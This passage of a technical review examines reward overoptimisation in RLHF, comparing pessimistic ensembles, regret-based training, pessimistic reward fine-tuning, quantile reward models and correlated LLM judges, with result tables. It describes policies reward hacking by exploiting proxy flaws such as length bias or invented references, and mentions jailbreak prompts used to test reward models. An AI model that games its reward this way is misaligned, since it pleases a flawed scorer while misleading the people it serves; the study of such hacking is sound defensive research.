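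However, the noise in this experiment is rather harmless because a random flip is equally likely for any pair of responses. Real raters may consistently prefer, say, longer answers, and all five proxies would then learn to overrate them. Eisenstein's group studied such shared errors directly.

An answer with a good gold score can also be wrong. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained by PPO on a single proxy kept repeating that Seattle–Tacoma was a major hub. The policies trained on the cautious rules didn't do this, but one placed the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south of the centre. This is only one example, but it shows that pessimism can remove a flaw that the proxies disagree about without making the answer more accurate.

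### A benchmark in which ensembles lose to a single proxy

In their 2026 paper on regret, Wang and colleagues compared more methods and found less favourable results for ensembles. The policy was a chat model with half a billion parameters, and the prompts came from Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. All methods except PPO used GRPO-style training with 16 responses per prompt. No method had a KL penalty in its loss. Each run lasted 300 updates, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

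Their main proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters, fine-tuned on pairs that the gold model had labelled. It agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of held-out pairs. The table shows each method's highest gold reward, measured as an improvement over the initial policy.

| Method | Reward models used | Peak gold reward | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret method, soft version | One proxy | 1.43 | 32.5 |
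| GRPO | One proxy | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | One proxy | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Regret method, hard version | One proxy | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Variance penalty | Ensemble of five | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble mean | Ensemble of five | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Plain worst case | One proxy | 0.79 | 33.3 |

Both ensembles did worse than GRPO on a single proxy, but this doesn't show that one reward model is better than five. Wang's group used five different small language models, each fine-tuned separately, rather than five copies of the main proxy. Their scores were on different scales, so the training code standardised each model's scores before combining them. The gold reward may be lower simply because these models are weaker than the main proxy.

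The fair comparison is between the two ensembles, because they used the same five models. The variance penalty, with a weight of 1, beat the mean by 0.06. This difference is small, but it is in the same direction as the results of Coste's group. Wang's group also ran the minimum as an additional check but did not report its gold reward.

The two studies probably disagree in part because Coste's group report the gold score at the end of training, whereas this table uses the peak. A method whose gold score climbs to 1.27 and then collapses is still scored at 1.27, which assumes the developer knew when to stop. Pessimism is supposed to help mainly after the peak, so comparing peaks is bound to undervalue it. But if a developer has a reliable evaluator and can stop early, the peak is the relevant number, and a cautious rule may not be worth its drawbacks.

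In this benchmark, Wang's group chose settings using a validation set scored by the gold model, a stronger reward model that was not used in the policy updates. For the winning version, they tried 20 combinations of two settings. A developer who has only the proxy could not tune the method this way, so the method's lead over GRPO may be smaller in practice.

They also repeated the benchmark with other proxies. When the proxy agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, all methods ended up close together, since a proxy that accurate leaves few errors for any form of caution to correct. When it agreed on 73.6%, overoptimisation was stronger and the methods differed more.

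### Why regret instead of the worst case

The plain worst case in the table is not the minimum of an ensemble. It uses one reward model and assumes that its scores for the responses to a prompt may be wrong by a total of at most δ. Training then prepares for the most harmful errors of that size. Lowering a response's reward hurts the policy in proportion to how often it gives that response, so the most harmful choice is to take all of δ from the most likely one. The policy should therefore maximise

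expected proxy reward − δ · (probability of the most likely response)

Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and δ is 0.5. Always giving the first response yields a penalized reward of 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Giving the first two equally often yields 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, which is the highest possible value. The optimal policy gives the best response only half the time because the penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, and would be the same if the policy concentrated on the worst response.

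Wang and colleagues argue that the policy should instead minimise regret, the difference between what it earns and what the best policy would have earned under the same true rewards. If an error lowers the reward of every good response, no policy could have done well, and there is little to regret. The worst errors are now those that make some alternative much better than what the policy does. The worst possible regret is

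δ + max over i of (r_i − δ·π_i) − Σ π_i·r_i

where r_i is the proxy reward of response i and π_i its probability. The maximum picks out a response that scores high but that the policy seldom gives. In the example, the best policy gives the first response 70% of the time and the second 30%, and its worst possible regret is 0.21. Always giving the first would risk a regret of 0.30, and the even split 0.35. The regret method therefore hedges too, but it keeps more of its probability on the response that the proxy ranks first.

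Wang's group prove that whenever the proxy ranks all the responses correctly, the policy that minimises regret earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case policy, even if the scores are wrong. This helps explain why the worst-case method did so badly with a fairly accurate proxy. But reward hacking happens where the ranking is wrong. If the response with the score of 1.0 is an exploit, the regret method gives it 70% of the time and the worst-case method only 50%. The theorem therefore shows that the worst-case method is too cautious when the proxy is good, but it doesn't show that minimising regret protects against a bad proxy.

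During training, the method adds a bonus to the scores before the algorithm computes the advantages. The bonus is largest for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely produces, which keeps the policy from concentrating on a single response. The soft version divides the bonus among the sampled responses, while the hard version gives all of it to one. Only the soft version, with a budget δ that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, beat ordinary GRPO.

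This method is quite different from pessimism as defined here because it uses no reward samples, doesn't estimate which responses are uncertain, and raises scores instead of lowering them. Its success is therefore evidence against assuming the worst about every response equally, but it is little evidence about the effect of taking a lower quantile of an ensemble.

### One pessimistic reward model

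Pessimism can also be trained into a single reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, call their method PET, for pessimistic reward fine-tuning. It starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats the following steps:

1. The initial policy writes 64 responses to each of several prompts, and the current reward model selects the one it scores highest.
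2. An update lowers the scores of the selected responses relative to the scores of reference responses.
3. The same update also penalises the reward model for mispredicting the human preference data.

Over many repetitions, this minimises

E[r(selected response)] − E[r(reference response)] + β · (prediction loss on the preference data)

where β here sets how closely the reward model must fit the data, and is not the coefficient of a KL penalty. The last term makes the pessimism selective. The reward model can't lower its scores for responses like those in the data without contradicting the human choices, but nothing holds up its score for an unfamiliar response. So the fine-tuning should lower scores mainly where the data is thin, without ever computing an uncertainty.

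Xu's group claim that a KL penalty is unnecessary with such a reward model. They tested this by training policies with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person. The table shows how often the larger model preferred the policy's summary, with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | PPO with a KL penalty | PPO without a KL penalty |
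|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, the pessimistic reward model helped greatly. The policy trained with it moved very far from the reference policy and still wrote good summaries, so a large KL divergence isn't by itself a sign of reward hacking. Adding the KL penalty to the pessimistic reward model reduced the win rate, presumably because the combination was too cautious.

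The best result with the pessimistic reward model is only 0.6 points above the best result with the ordinary one, and the table gives no margin of error. On this task, PET replaced the KL penalty but did not clearly improve on it. PET did somewhat better when summaries were compared directly, with win rates of 50.1% to 72.0% against the other methods.

The evidence for dropping the penalty also comes from this one task, with one size of model. Xu's group compared runs with and without the penalty only on the summaries. They also trained a policy to continue film reviews in a positive tone, where PET without a penalty scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with an ordinary reward model and a penalty. But the true reward on the film reviews was just the probability that the text sounds positive, so a policy that wrote the same enthusiastic sentence every time might score well. A KL penalty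 is partly meant to prevent this kind of collapse.

PET also helped with best-of-N selection, but less as N grew. With 16 responses it raised the win rate from 28.4% to 38.2%, and with 128 responses only from 34.2% to 36.8%. The ordinary reward model's win rate had not begun to fall at 128, so PET improved selection here even though there was no visible overoptimisation to prevent.

The experiment went well beyond PET's theoretical guarantee, which applies to policies that select the best of N responses, provided that the preference data covers them and the reward model can represent the true reward. By the formula above, selecting the best of 64 responses gives a KL divergence of at most about 3.2, whereas the policy trained without a penalty reached 114. That policy must have written many summaries that 64 samples would almost never contain, so the fine-tuning had little chance to lower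 their scores individually. The reward model apparently generalised well enough on this task, but longer training might still lead the policy to an exploit that the 64 samples never included.

The conference version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, also reports that the ordinary reward model was biased towards long responses and that the fine-tuned one showed little of this bias. This could plausibly explain the fine-tuned model's success, since a policy can easily exploit length and 64 samples will usually include some long answers.

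### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble of five separate reward models uses five times the memory of one and has to score each response five times. Coste et al. consider this overhead small compared with pretraining a larger reward model, but it becomes substantial when each reward model is large.

The reward models in an ensemble can share most of their computation. A reward model typically consists of a language model that turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small linear layer, called a head, that turns the embedding into a score. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three heads on one language model and used the lowest of their three scores. They used a proxy with 1.3 billion parameters, a gold model with 6.7 billion, and the same kind of instructions as Coste's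 group. The policy reached about the same gold score as with three separate reward models, and the shared model needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

They did not train a policy on the mean reward, so their experiment shows that a minimum that needs less compute works about as well as a full one, but not that the minimum works better than the mean. They also limited the ensemble to three members because, they write, Coste's group had found no gain from a fourth or fifth, but Coste's group had found a noticeable gain from the fourth.

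Sharing the language model may also make the heads agree too often, since they all take the same embedding as input. Ahmed's group mention an earlier study by Gleave and Irving (2022), which found that disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to the reward model's errors. They suggest that the results differ because the earlier study used a different task, summarization.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need no reward samples at all. They compute the uncertainty of a score from the embedding of the response:

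u = b · √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e ), with M = λI + Σ e_i e_iᵀ

Here e is the embedding of the new response, and the sum runs over the embeddings e_i of all the responses in the reward model's training data. The factor b sets the width of the margin, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that makes M invertible.

Suppose, for example, that e has length 1, that n training responses have exactly this embedding, and that the embeddings of all the others are perpendicular to it. Then u equals b/√(λ + n), which shrinks with n almost like the 1/√n margin for an action with n trials in offline reinforcement learning. The formula therefore roughly counts the training responses that resemble a new one, even though no two essays are the same. It also takes little compute, because M⁻¹ has to be computed only once.

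Zhang's group consider subtracting u from every score too pessimistic. Their method, AdvPO, instead looks for a single alternative head, within the range that the training data allows, that scores the policy's responses as low as possible relative to a set of reference responses. The policy then trains on that head's scores.

An error about length illustrates the difference. If the head gives too much weight to length, it overrates long answers and underrates short ones, and if it gives too little, it does the reverse, so no single error in that weight can make it overrate both. A separate penalty on each response would still lower both scores, whereas AdvPO guards against only one error at a time. Comparing with reference responses reduces the pessimism further, since an error that affects the policy's responses and the reference responses equally cancels out.

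AdvPO keeps the usual KL penalty, so its results don't show whether pessimism can replace that penalty. Zhang's group report that AdvPO reduced overoptimisation on Anthropic's dialogue dataset and on Reddit summaries, and that human-assisted evaluations favoured it over ordinary PPO and earlier uncertainty-based methods.

The theory behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network and allows for a constant error that u doesn't include. More importantly, u measures only how unfamiliar the embedding is. If the language model's embedding of a fabricated answer is nearly the same as those of the good answers in its training data, u will be small and the method will treat a score that is too high as reliable.

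## Reward models that predict a distribution

An ensemble produces several scores for a response, one from each model. A single reward model can also produce several numbers if its output layer describes a distribution of scores. Hahami and colleagues argue that pessimism should start from such a distribution.

The output layer usually gives one of three things: a mean and a variance, which describe a normal distribution; a probability for each of several fixed score values; or quantiles, such as the scores below which 5%, 10% and 15% of the labels should lie. All three need only one pass through the language model, so predicting a distribution takes hardly more compute than predicting a single score. We can then apply any rule from the mean to the minimum to the predicted quantiles, as if they were the scores of an ensemble. But the spread of the quantiles has a different source from the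 spread of an ensemble's scores, and how useful it is against reward hacking depends on that source.

### How a model learns a quantile

Ordinary regression penalises the squared difference between prediction and label, which pulls the prediction towards the mean of the labels. Quantile regression uses the pinball loss instead. For a quantile level τ, a label r and a prediction q, the loss is

τ · (r − q) if the label is above the prediction, and (1 − τ) · (q − r) if it is below

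With τ at 0.3, the loss is 0.3 for a prediction one point too low and 0.7 for a prediction one point too high. Suppose five raters give a response 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points. The table shows the total loss for several predictions.

| Prediction | Cost of labels above it | Cost of labels below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 × 22 = 6.6 | 0 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 5.4 (the mean) | 0.3 × 4.8 = 1.44 | 0.7 × 4.8 = 3.36 | 4.8 |
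| 6 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 | 5.1 |

The lowest loss is at 5, which is the 30% quantile of the five ratings. This works for any distribution of labels. If we raise q slightly, the loss grows at a rate of 1 − τ for each label below q and shrinks at a rate of τ for each label above it. With F(q) as the share of labels below q, the average rate of change is

(1 − τ) · F(q) − τ · (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

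This is zero where F(q) equals τ, so the best prediction has a fraction τ of the labels below it. A model with nineteen outputs, each trained with its own τ, therefore learns nineteen quantiles of the distribution.

The training data usually contains only one label per response, so the model has to learn the spread from the labels of responses it represents similarly. The predicted spread therefore mixes disagreement between raters with real differences in quality that the model doesn't detect.

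### Dorka's quantile reward model

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, built an early reward model of this kind. Its base is an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model that had already been used as an ordinary reward model. Dorka froze it and trained only small additions, in two steps.

The first step uses ratings of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability, all rescaled from 0 to 1. For each attribute, 19 linear quantile regressions predict the quantiles from 5% to 95%. The second step trains a gating network, which takes only the prompt as input and assigns a weight to each attribute. It might give readability more weight for a programming question. Each quantile of the final distribution is the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at the same level. The gating network learns from comparisons between responses,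 some labelled by people and many by language models, using the mean of the final distribution as the score.

Averaging quantiles does not produce a mixture distribution, although Dorka calls the result one. Suppose an answer is certain to get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and both attributes have a weight of one half. In a real mixture, half of the probability would lie at 0.1, so the 20% quantile would be 0.1. The averaged quantiles are 0.5 at every level, so the model predicts 0.5 with no uncertainty. Spread within an attribute therefore widens the predicted distribution, but conflict between attributes does not.

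On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, the quantile model scored 91.2. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8, and the ordinary reward model used as the base scored 83.6. Most of the improvement over the base therefore seems to come from the attributes and the gating network, which ArmoRM also has, and very little from the quantiles.

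Dorka's reinforcement learning test did not train on a low quantile. The reward was an exponential utility, averaged over all the predicted quantiles Q(τ):

reward = average of −exp(−λ · Q(τ))

Low quantiles have more influence on this average than high ones, and λ determines how much more. But raising the 95% quantile still raises the reward a little, which it wouldn't do if the reward were the 5% quantile.

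This utility ranks individual responses in the same order as the entropic rule with β = 1/λ, because the entropic rule takes a logarithm of the same average. Training with the two differs, however, because the policy gradient averages the reward over many responses. With λ = 4 and no uncertainty in the scores, a policy that always earns 0.5 has an average utility of −0.135, while one that earns 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half has −0.245. The entropic rule gives both policies an average of 0.5. Dorka's reward thus penalises variation in the policy's own results as well as uncertainty about each score, and an experiment that uses it can't show which of the two penalties caused the result.

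The experiment compared this utility with the plain mean of the same distribution. Both policies started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and trained with RLOO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. RLOO compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt, and in this experiment there was only one other. At the end of training, the risk-averse policy had higher predicted quantiles from 5% to 25% and about the same expected reward as the other policy.

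Dorka concludes from this that the risk-averse policy gives fewer extremely bad responses. That may be true, but Dorka did not count bad responses or have a person or another model grade the responses. The quantiles in the comparison came from the same reward model that supplied the training reward. They show that training raised the numbers that the utility weights most, but a policy that had learned to exploit the low-quantile outputs would have produced the same curves.

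### When the spread comes from the raters

Dorka's method needs ratings on an absolute scale. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) learns a distribution from comparisons alone. It addresses hidden context, which is anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't visible to the reward model, such as who the rater is.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the students who give feedback come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. We can add some invented scores to see what different rules would do:

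| Answer | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Mean | 10% quantile | 30% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Leaves it out | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The answer that mentions the grant has the higher mean, but 80% of raters would choose the other answer, so an ordinary reward model would learn to score that one higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training on comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of being chosen over another response. With only two answers, this is a majority vote. An ordinary reward score therefore isn't the mean of the raters' judgments, even before any pessimistic adjustment.

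The 10% quantile reverses the majority's choice in favour of the low-income students, but the 30% quantile doesn't, because the minority makes up less than 30%. A low quantile therefore protects a dissatisfied minority only if the minority is larger than the quantile level, so a developer has to decide how large a minority must be to block an answer.

One version of their method predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. If raters preferred response a to response b, the loss is

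−log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If 80% of raters prefer a, the fraction should be about 0.84. A small lead with little spread fits this as well as a large lead with a lot of spread, so only comparisons with other responses can separate the two. Sometimes even those are not enough. The paper proves that no method can always recover the mean utility from comparisons, however many there are, because a comparison doesn't show how strongly a rater feels. In the example, comparisons reveal that low-income students want to read about the grant, but not that leaving it out costs them 0.8 points.

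The main experiment used Anthropic's data, in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained the reward model on both halves together, without labeling which half each pair came from. They then tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, each with one safe and one harmful response. The table shows how often the reward model ranked the harmful response higher, and how often its ranking matched people's judgments of which of two responses to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

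| Reward model and score | Training data | Harmful response preferred | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities of fixed scores, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
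| Probabilities of fixed scores, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the second type of distribution, scoring by the 1% quantile instead of the mean cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing helpfulness. The gain over the ordinary model is smaller, because the distributional models did worse than the ordinary model when scored by their means. For the normal distribution, the gain over the ordinary model was less than five points, and agreement fell by almost two points.

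The low quantile worked because harmful answers to jailbreaks are often narrowly helpful. One prompt asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The reward model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal, but also a higher variance, so the article's low quantile was below the refusal's. The model had learned to predict a wide spread of scores for such answers because people judge them very differently depending on their instructions. The low quantile acted much like a minimum over two criteria, without needing labels for which criterion each rater had used.

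The experiment scored existing pairs of responses and did not train a policy on the quantile. The paper states that the method does not model uncertainty from limited data, and that the spread may remain even with infinite data.

### UARM keeps the median and shrinks the update

Pan and colleagues also use a quantile model to estimate the uncertainty for their weighted advantages. Their method, UARM (Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling), uses the median of the predicted distribution as the reward, which isn't pessimistic. The only caution comes from a weight that shrinks the advantage based on the width of a prediction interval.

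UARM uses conformal prediction to set that width, a technique that checks predictions against labels that the model did not train on. With ten intervals and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. The model predicts eleven quantiles, from 0% to 100%. They divide the range of scores into ten intervals, each of which should contain a tenth of the labels.
2. For each answer in a calibration set, the procedure counts how many neighbouring intervals the narrowest block must have before it contains the answer's real label.
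3. It sorts these counts and takes the one 90% of the way up, which is the 900th if there are 999 calibration answers.
4. For a new answer, it takes the narrowest block with that many intervals. The width of the block is the uncertainty.

If new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration set, at least 90% of their labels will fall inside the interval. But this is an average over all answers, so it would still hold if the intervals contained every label for the 90% of answers that are ordinary and none for the 10% that are unusual. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result, that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual answer, but they have to assume that the learned quantiles approach the true ones and that the labels have a single peak. The second assumption rules out answers that split the raters into two camps. Policy training also moves answers away from the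 calibration set by design, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the method less reliable.

The width then becomes a noise variance N_i for each response in the GRPO group. The procedure subtracts the average noise from the variance of the group's rewards, and the remainder S serves as the variance due to real differences in quality. The advantage is

A_i = S / (S + N_i) · (r_i − group mean) / √S

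Pan and colleagues compute N_i by dividing the interval's width by 1.645 and squaring the result. A 90% interval of a normal distribution is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, so this makes the standard deviation twice as large as it should be and the variance four times as large. Suppose the group's rewards have a standard deviation of 2 and each reward has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.9. GRPO's updates then shrink to 44% of their usual size, instead of the 89% that the correct variance would give.

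The subtraction can also have the unwanted effect of making training push a good answer down harder than plain GRPO does. In Pan and colleagues' example of the brief tip, where the bloated answer scored 20 and the good one 8, suppose the interval is 20 points wide for the bloated answer and 2 points wide for the others. The formula lowers the bloated answer's advantage from 1.66 to about 0.17, as intended. But it also roughly doubles the good answer's negative advantage, from −0.15 to about −0.33, because √S is only 2.4, whereas the ordinary standard deviation was 6.6.

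The experiments test only how well UARM predicts ratings, although the abstract claims that it reduces reward hacking. The datasets are HelpSteer (ratings of helpfulness), UltraFeedback (overall scores) and PKU-SafeRLHF (the severity of harm). Each method is scored only on the half of the test answers for which its own uncertainty is lowest. The table compares UARM with some of the thirteen baselines. Each cell gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, followed by the mean absolute error.

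| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 / 0.595 | 0.563 / 0.832 | 0.850 / 0.206 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 / 0.509 | 0.632 / 0.507 | 0.881 / 0.167 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.409 / 0.458 | 0.623 / 0.510 | 0.881 / 0.305 |
| Normalizing flows (MCNF) | 0.527 / 0.507 | 0.769 / 0.513 | 0.955 / 0.059 |
| CLEAR, which combines both kinds of uncertainty | 0.521 / 0.478 | 0.770 / 0.513 | 0.940 / 0.096 |
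| UARM | 0.543 / 0.423 | 0.794 / 0.461 | 0.985 / 0.016 |

UARM had the best result on every dataset, although its lead in R² over the strongest baseline was only 0.016 to 0.030. A method can do well in this comparison either by predicting ratings accurately or by identifying which of its predictions are good. UARM's result on a random half would separate these two explanations, but the table doesn't include it. The mean absolute error also favours UARM somewhat, because the median minimises it.

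### A disputed answer and a misjudged answer

In the UARM results, predicted spread seems to track error measured against individual ratings. Suppose half of all raters give an answer 3 points and the other half give it 9. A reward model that predicts 6 matches the average exactly but misses every rating by 3 points. A method that marks this answer as uncertain does well in the test without detecting any mistake in the reward. For reward hacking, the relevant error is the difference between the reward and the answer's true quality, which a test on individual ratings can't isolate.

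Either of the two kinds of error can be large when the other is small. If nearly all raters in the training data liked confident answers with references, a new answer with invented references may get predicted quantiles between 0.85 and 0.95. Its 5% quantile is 0.85, and no rule that uses only these quantiles can give it a lower score. A correct but blunt answer may get quantiles between 0.3 and 0.9 because some raters dislike the tone. Training on the 5% quantile would favour the answer with invented references, which scores 0.85 against 0.3 for the correct one.

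Rating spread does reveal misjudged answers in one case. If the training data contains many fluent chemistry answers, half of them wrong, and the reward model can't tell which, the labels for such answers will be partly high and partly low. The predicted low quantile will then be low for all of them, including a wrong one that the mean overrates. This works only for mistakes that the raters noticed and that are common in the training data, so it won't catch an exploit that first appears during policy training.

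*RewardUQ* tests uncertainty estimates meant to reflect a reward model's lack of knowledge. It compares two kinds of ensemble, a Bayesian output layer, and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. It doesn't test quantile models. Each method gives every response a reward interval, and a prediction about which of two responses is better counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. With a good method, right predictions should be confident more often than wrong ones. If 40% of right predictions and 20% of wrong ones are confident, the simplest version of the paper's score is the difference, 0.2. A useless uncertainty estimate would score zero.

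No method was best in every case. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the method, and models that had already trained as reward models did better. Dorka and Pan's group both started from such a model. Larger models were more accurate but also more overconfident, which reduced the benefit of their accuracy. Calibration looked good by comparison, with an average gap of less than 10 percentage points between predicted and actual preferences in most cases. However, the intervals are scored only on how far the actual preference rate falls outside them, so a method could score perfectly by making every interval wide enough. The study excluded reinforcement learning by design, so it doesn't show whether the intervals widen on answers that a policy has optimised.

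### An audit of predicted risk in games

To check a predicted distribution properly, we need the true one. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) obtained it for agents that play simple video games and predict a distribution of future points for each action. A game can restart from a saved position, so Prasad replayed each tested position 2,000 times per action and compared the results with the prediction.

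The audit focused on positions where the predictions imply a trade-off between the two best actions, such as a higher average against a better worst case. These are the positions where a cautious rule and the mean can choose differently. The table shows the results for the agents that learn by quantile regression. Its first row covers the 2% of positions with the largest predicted trade-offs. "Refuted" means that the predicted trade-off was larger than the replays could plausibly support. The last two rows cover the positions within that 2% where the replays clearly showed which action was safer, and they show how often each rule chose that action.

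| | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted trade-offs refuted | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| Correlation of predicted and real trade-offs | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Safer action chosen by predicted CVaR | 81% | 34% | 52% |
| Safer action chosen by predicted mean | 44% | 63% | 48% |

The predicted risk had practically no relation to the real risk. In some Breakout positions, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 replays ended with the same result, but the agent still predicted a wide distribution for each action. Acting on the predictions helped in one game and hurt in another, and Prasad found no way to tell in advance whether it would help. Two other types of agent had similar problems. An ensemble of five reduced the number of false trade-offs, but the correlation stayed near zero.

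Recalibration didn't help either. The best correction passed the audit only by shrinking the largest predictions until they no longer indicated any real trade-off, so a better scale could not have recovered usable information about risk from the predictions. Good calibration therefore isn't enough to show that a reward model's low quantiles are useful.

The rest of the result carries over less easily, because Prasad attributes the false risk to bootstrapping, in which the agent learns from its own predictions about later positions while its behaviour keeps changing. The reward models of Dorka and of Pan's group learn from fixed human or machine ratings instead. In a simple test game with known risks, the same type of agent learned the risks well, with a correlation of 0.92. Networks of the same design could also reproduce the true distributions when trained on them directly. A quantile reward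 model may therefore estimate the spread of ratings for familiar answers quite accurately.

The problem of selection probably does carry over. The largest predicted risks in the audit were the least reliable, partly because picking the largest values also picks the largest errors. Policy training instead favors answers whose predicted low quantile is too high. A developer could audit a reward model similarly by taking pairs of answers from late in training that the mean and the low quantile rank differently, and collecting many new ratings of each answer. Ratings from the usual raters would show whether the predicted disagreement is real. Experts would need to check the content to determine whether the low quantile catches misjudged answers.

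## Errors that all the samples share

Pessimism's most important assumption is that reward samples disagree where the reward is wrong. Suppose five reward models give a bad answer 0.90, 0.92, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.95. The mean is 0.93 and the minimum is 0.90, so using the most cautious score lowers the reward by only 0.03. If every reward model overrates an answer by at least half a point, the minimum also overrates it by at least that much.

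The honest answer from the earlier example, with four scores of 0.6 and one of 0.7, now scores lower than the bad answer under every rule from the mean to the minimum. The variance penalty increases the bad answer's lead, because the five models' scores vary less for the bad answer (a variance of 0.0004) than for the honest one (0.0016).

### How many independent scorers a panel is worth

Suppose each of k scorers makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two scorers have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean error is then

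σ² · [1 + (k − 1)·ρ] / k

With n independent scorers it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent scorers that the panel is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

Without correlation this is k. With any positive correlation, it can't exceed 1/ρ, however many scorers we add.

| Number of scorers | n_eff at ρ = 0.39 | n_eff at ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
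| 9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Upper limit | 2.6 | 5.0 |

Correlated errors weaken a penalty based on disagreement even more than they weaken averaging. We can split each error into a part that all scorers share, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Only the private part makes the scores differ. With nine scorers and ρ at 0.39, the mean has a typical error of 0.68σ, but estimating that error from the spread of the scores, assuming independence, gives 0.26σ. With 100 scorers, the estimate falls to 0.08σ while the real error is still 0.63σ.

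A larger penalty weight can make up for shared errors only if they tend to be large where private errors are large. An answer that every scorer overrates for the same reason has a large shared error but may have little private error.

### Nine judges, about two votes

The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven families as judges. Each judge read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. Across the 1,000 pairs, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

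The result was similar on two other sets of sentences and on a test of choosing the better of two responses, where the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped, and the best stable method closed only about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

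How often the judges were wrong without disagreeing matters more for pessimism. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of these verdicts were wrong. Kohli calculates that the rate would be about 0.02% if the judges were independent. On the other 681 pairs, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Errors were therefore more likely when the judges disagreed, and about 250 of the panel's 280 errors had at least one dissenting vote. But about 430 correct verdicts were also disputed, so a rule that rejects every disputed verdict would discard more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

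These figures describe a fixed set of questions. During training, a cautious rule gives the highest reward to answers that every judge accepts, so it will tend to push the policy toward the roughly 30 errors in 280 that no judge disputed.

Some of the shared errors may not be real errors, because people disagreed about many of the pairs. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same label.

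Judges can also be more varied than this. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels in 2,458 cases. In each case, the judge decided whether a long research report or the record of a coding session met one specific requirement. Among three of the strongest judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7), the sets of errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% for research and 20.6% for coding.

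If this overlap is the share of all errors made by either judge that both made, independent judges with similar error rates would have overlapped by about 4% and 7%. The observed overlaps then correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.25, little more than half of what Kohli found. So how much a panel helps depends a lot on the task.

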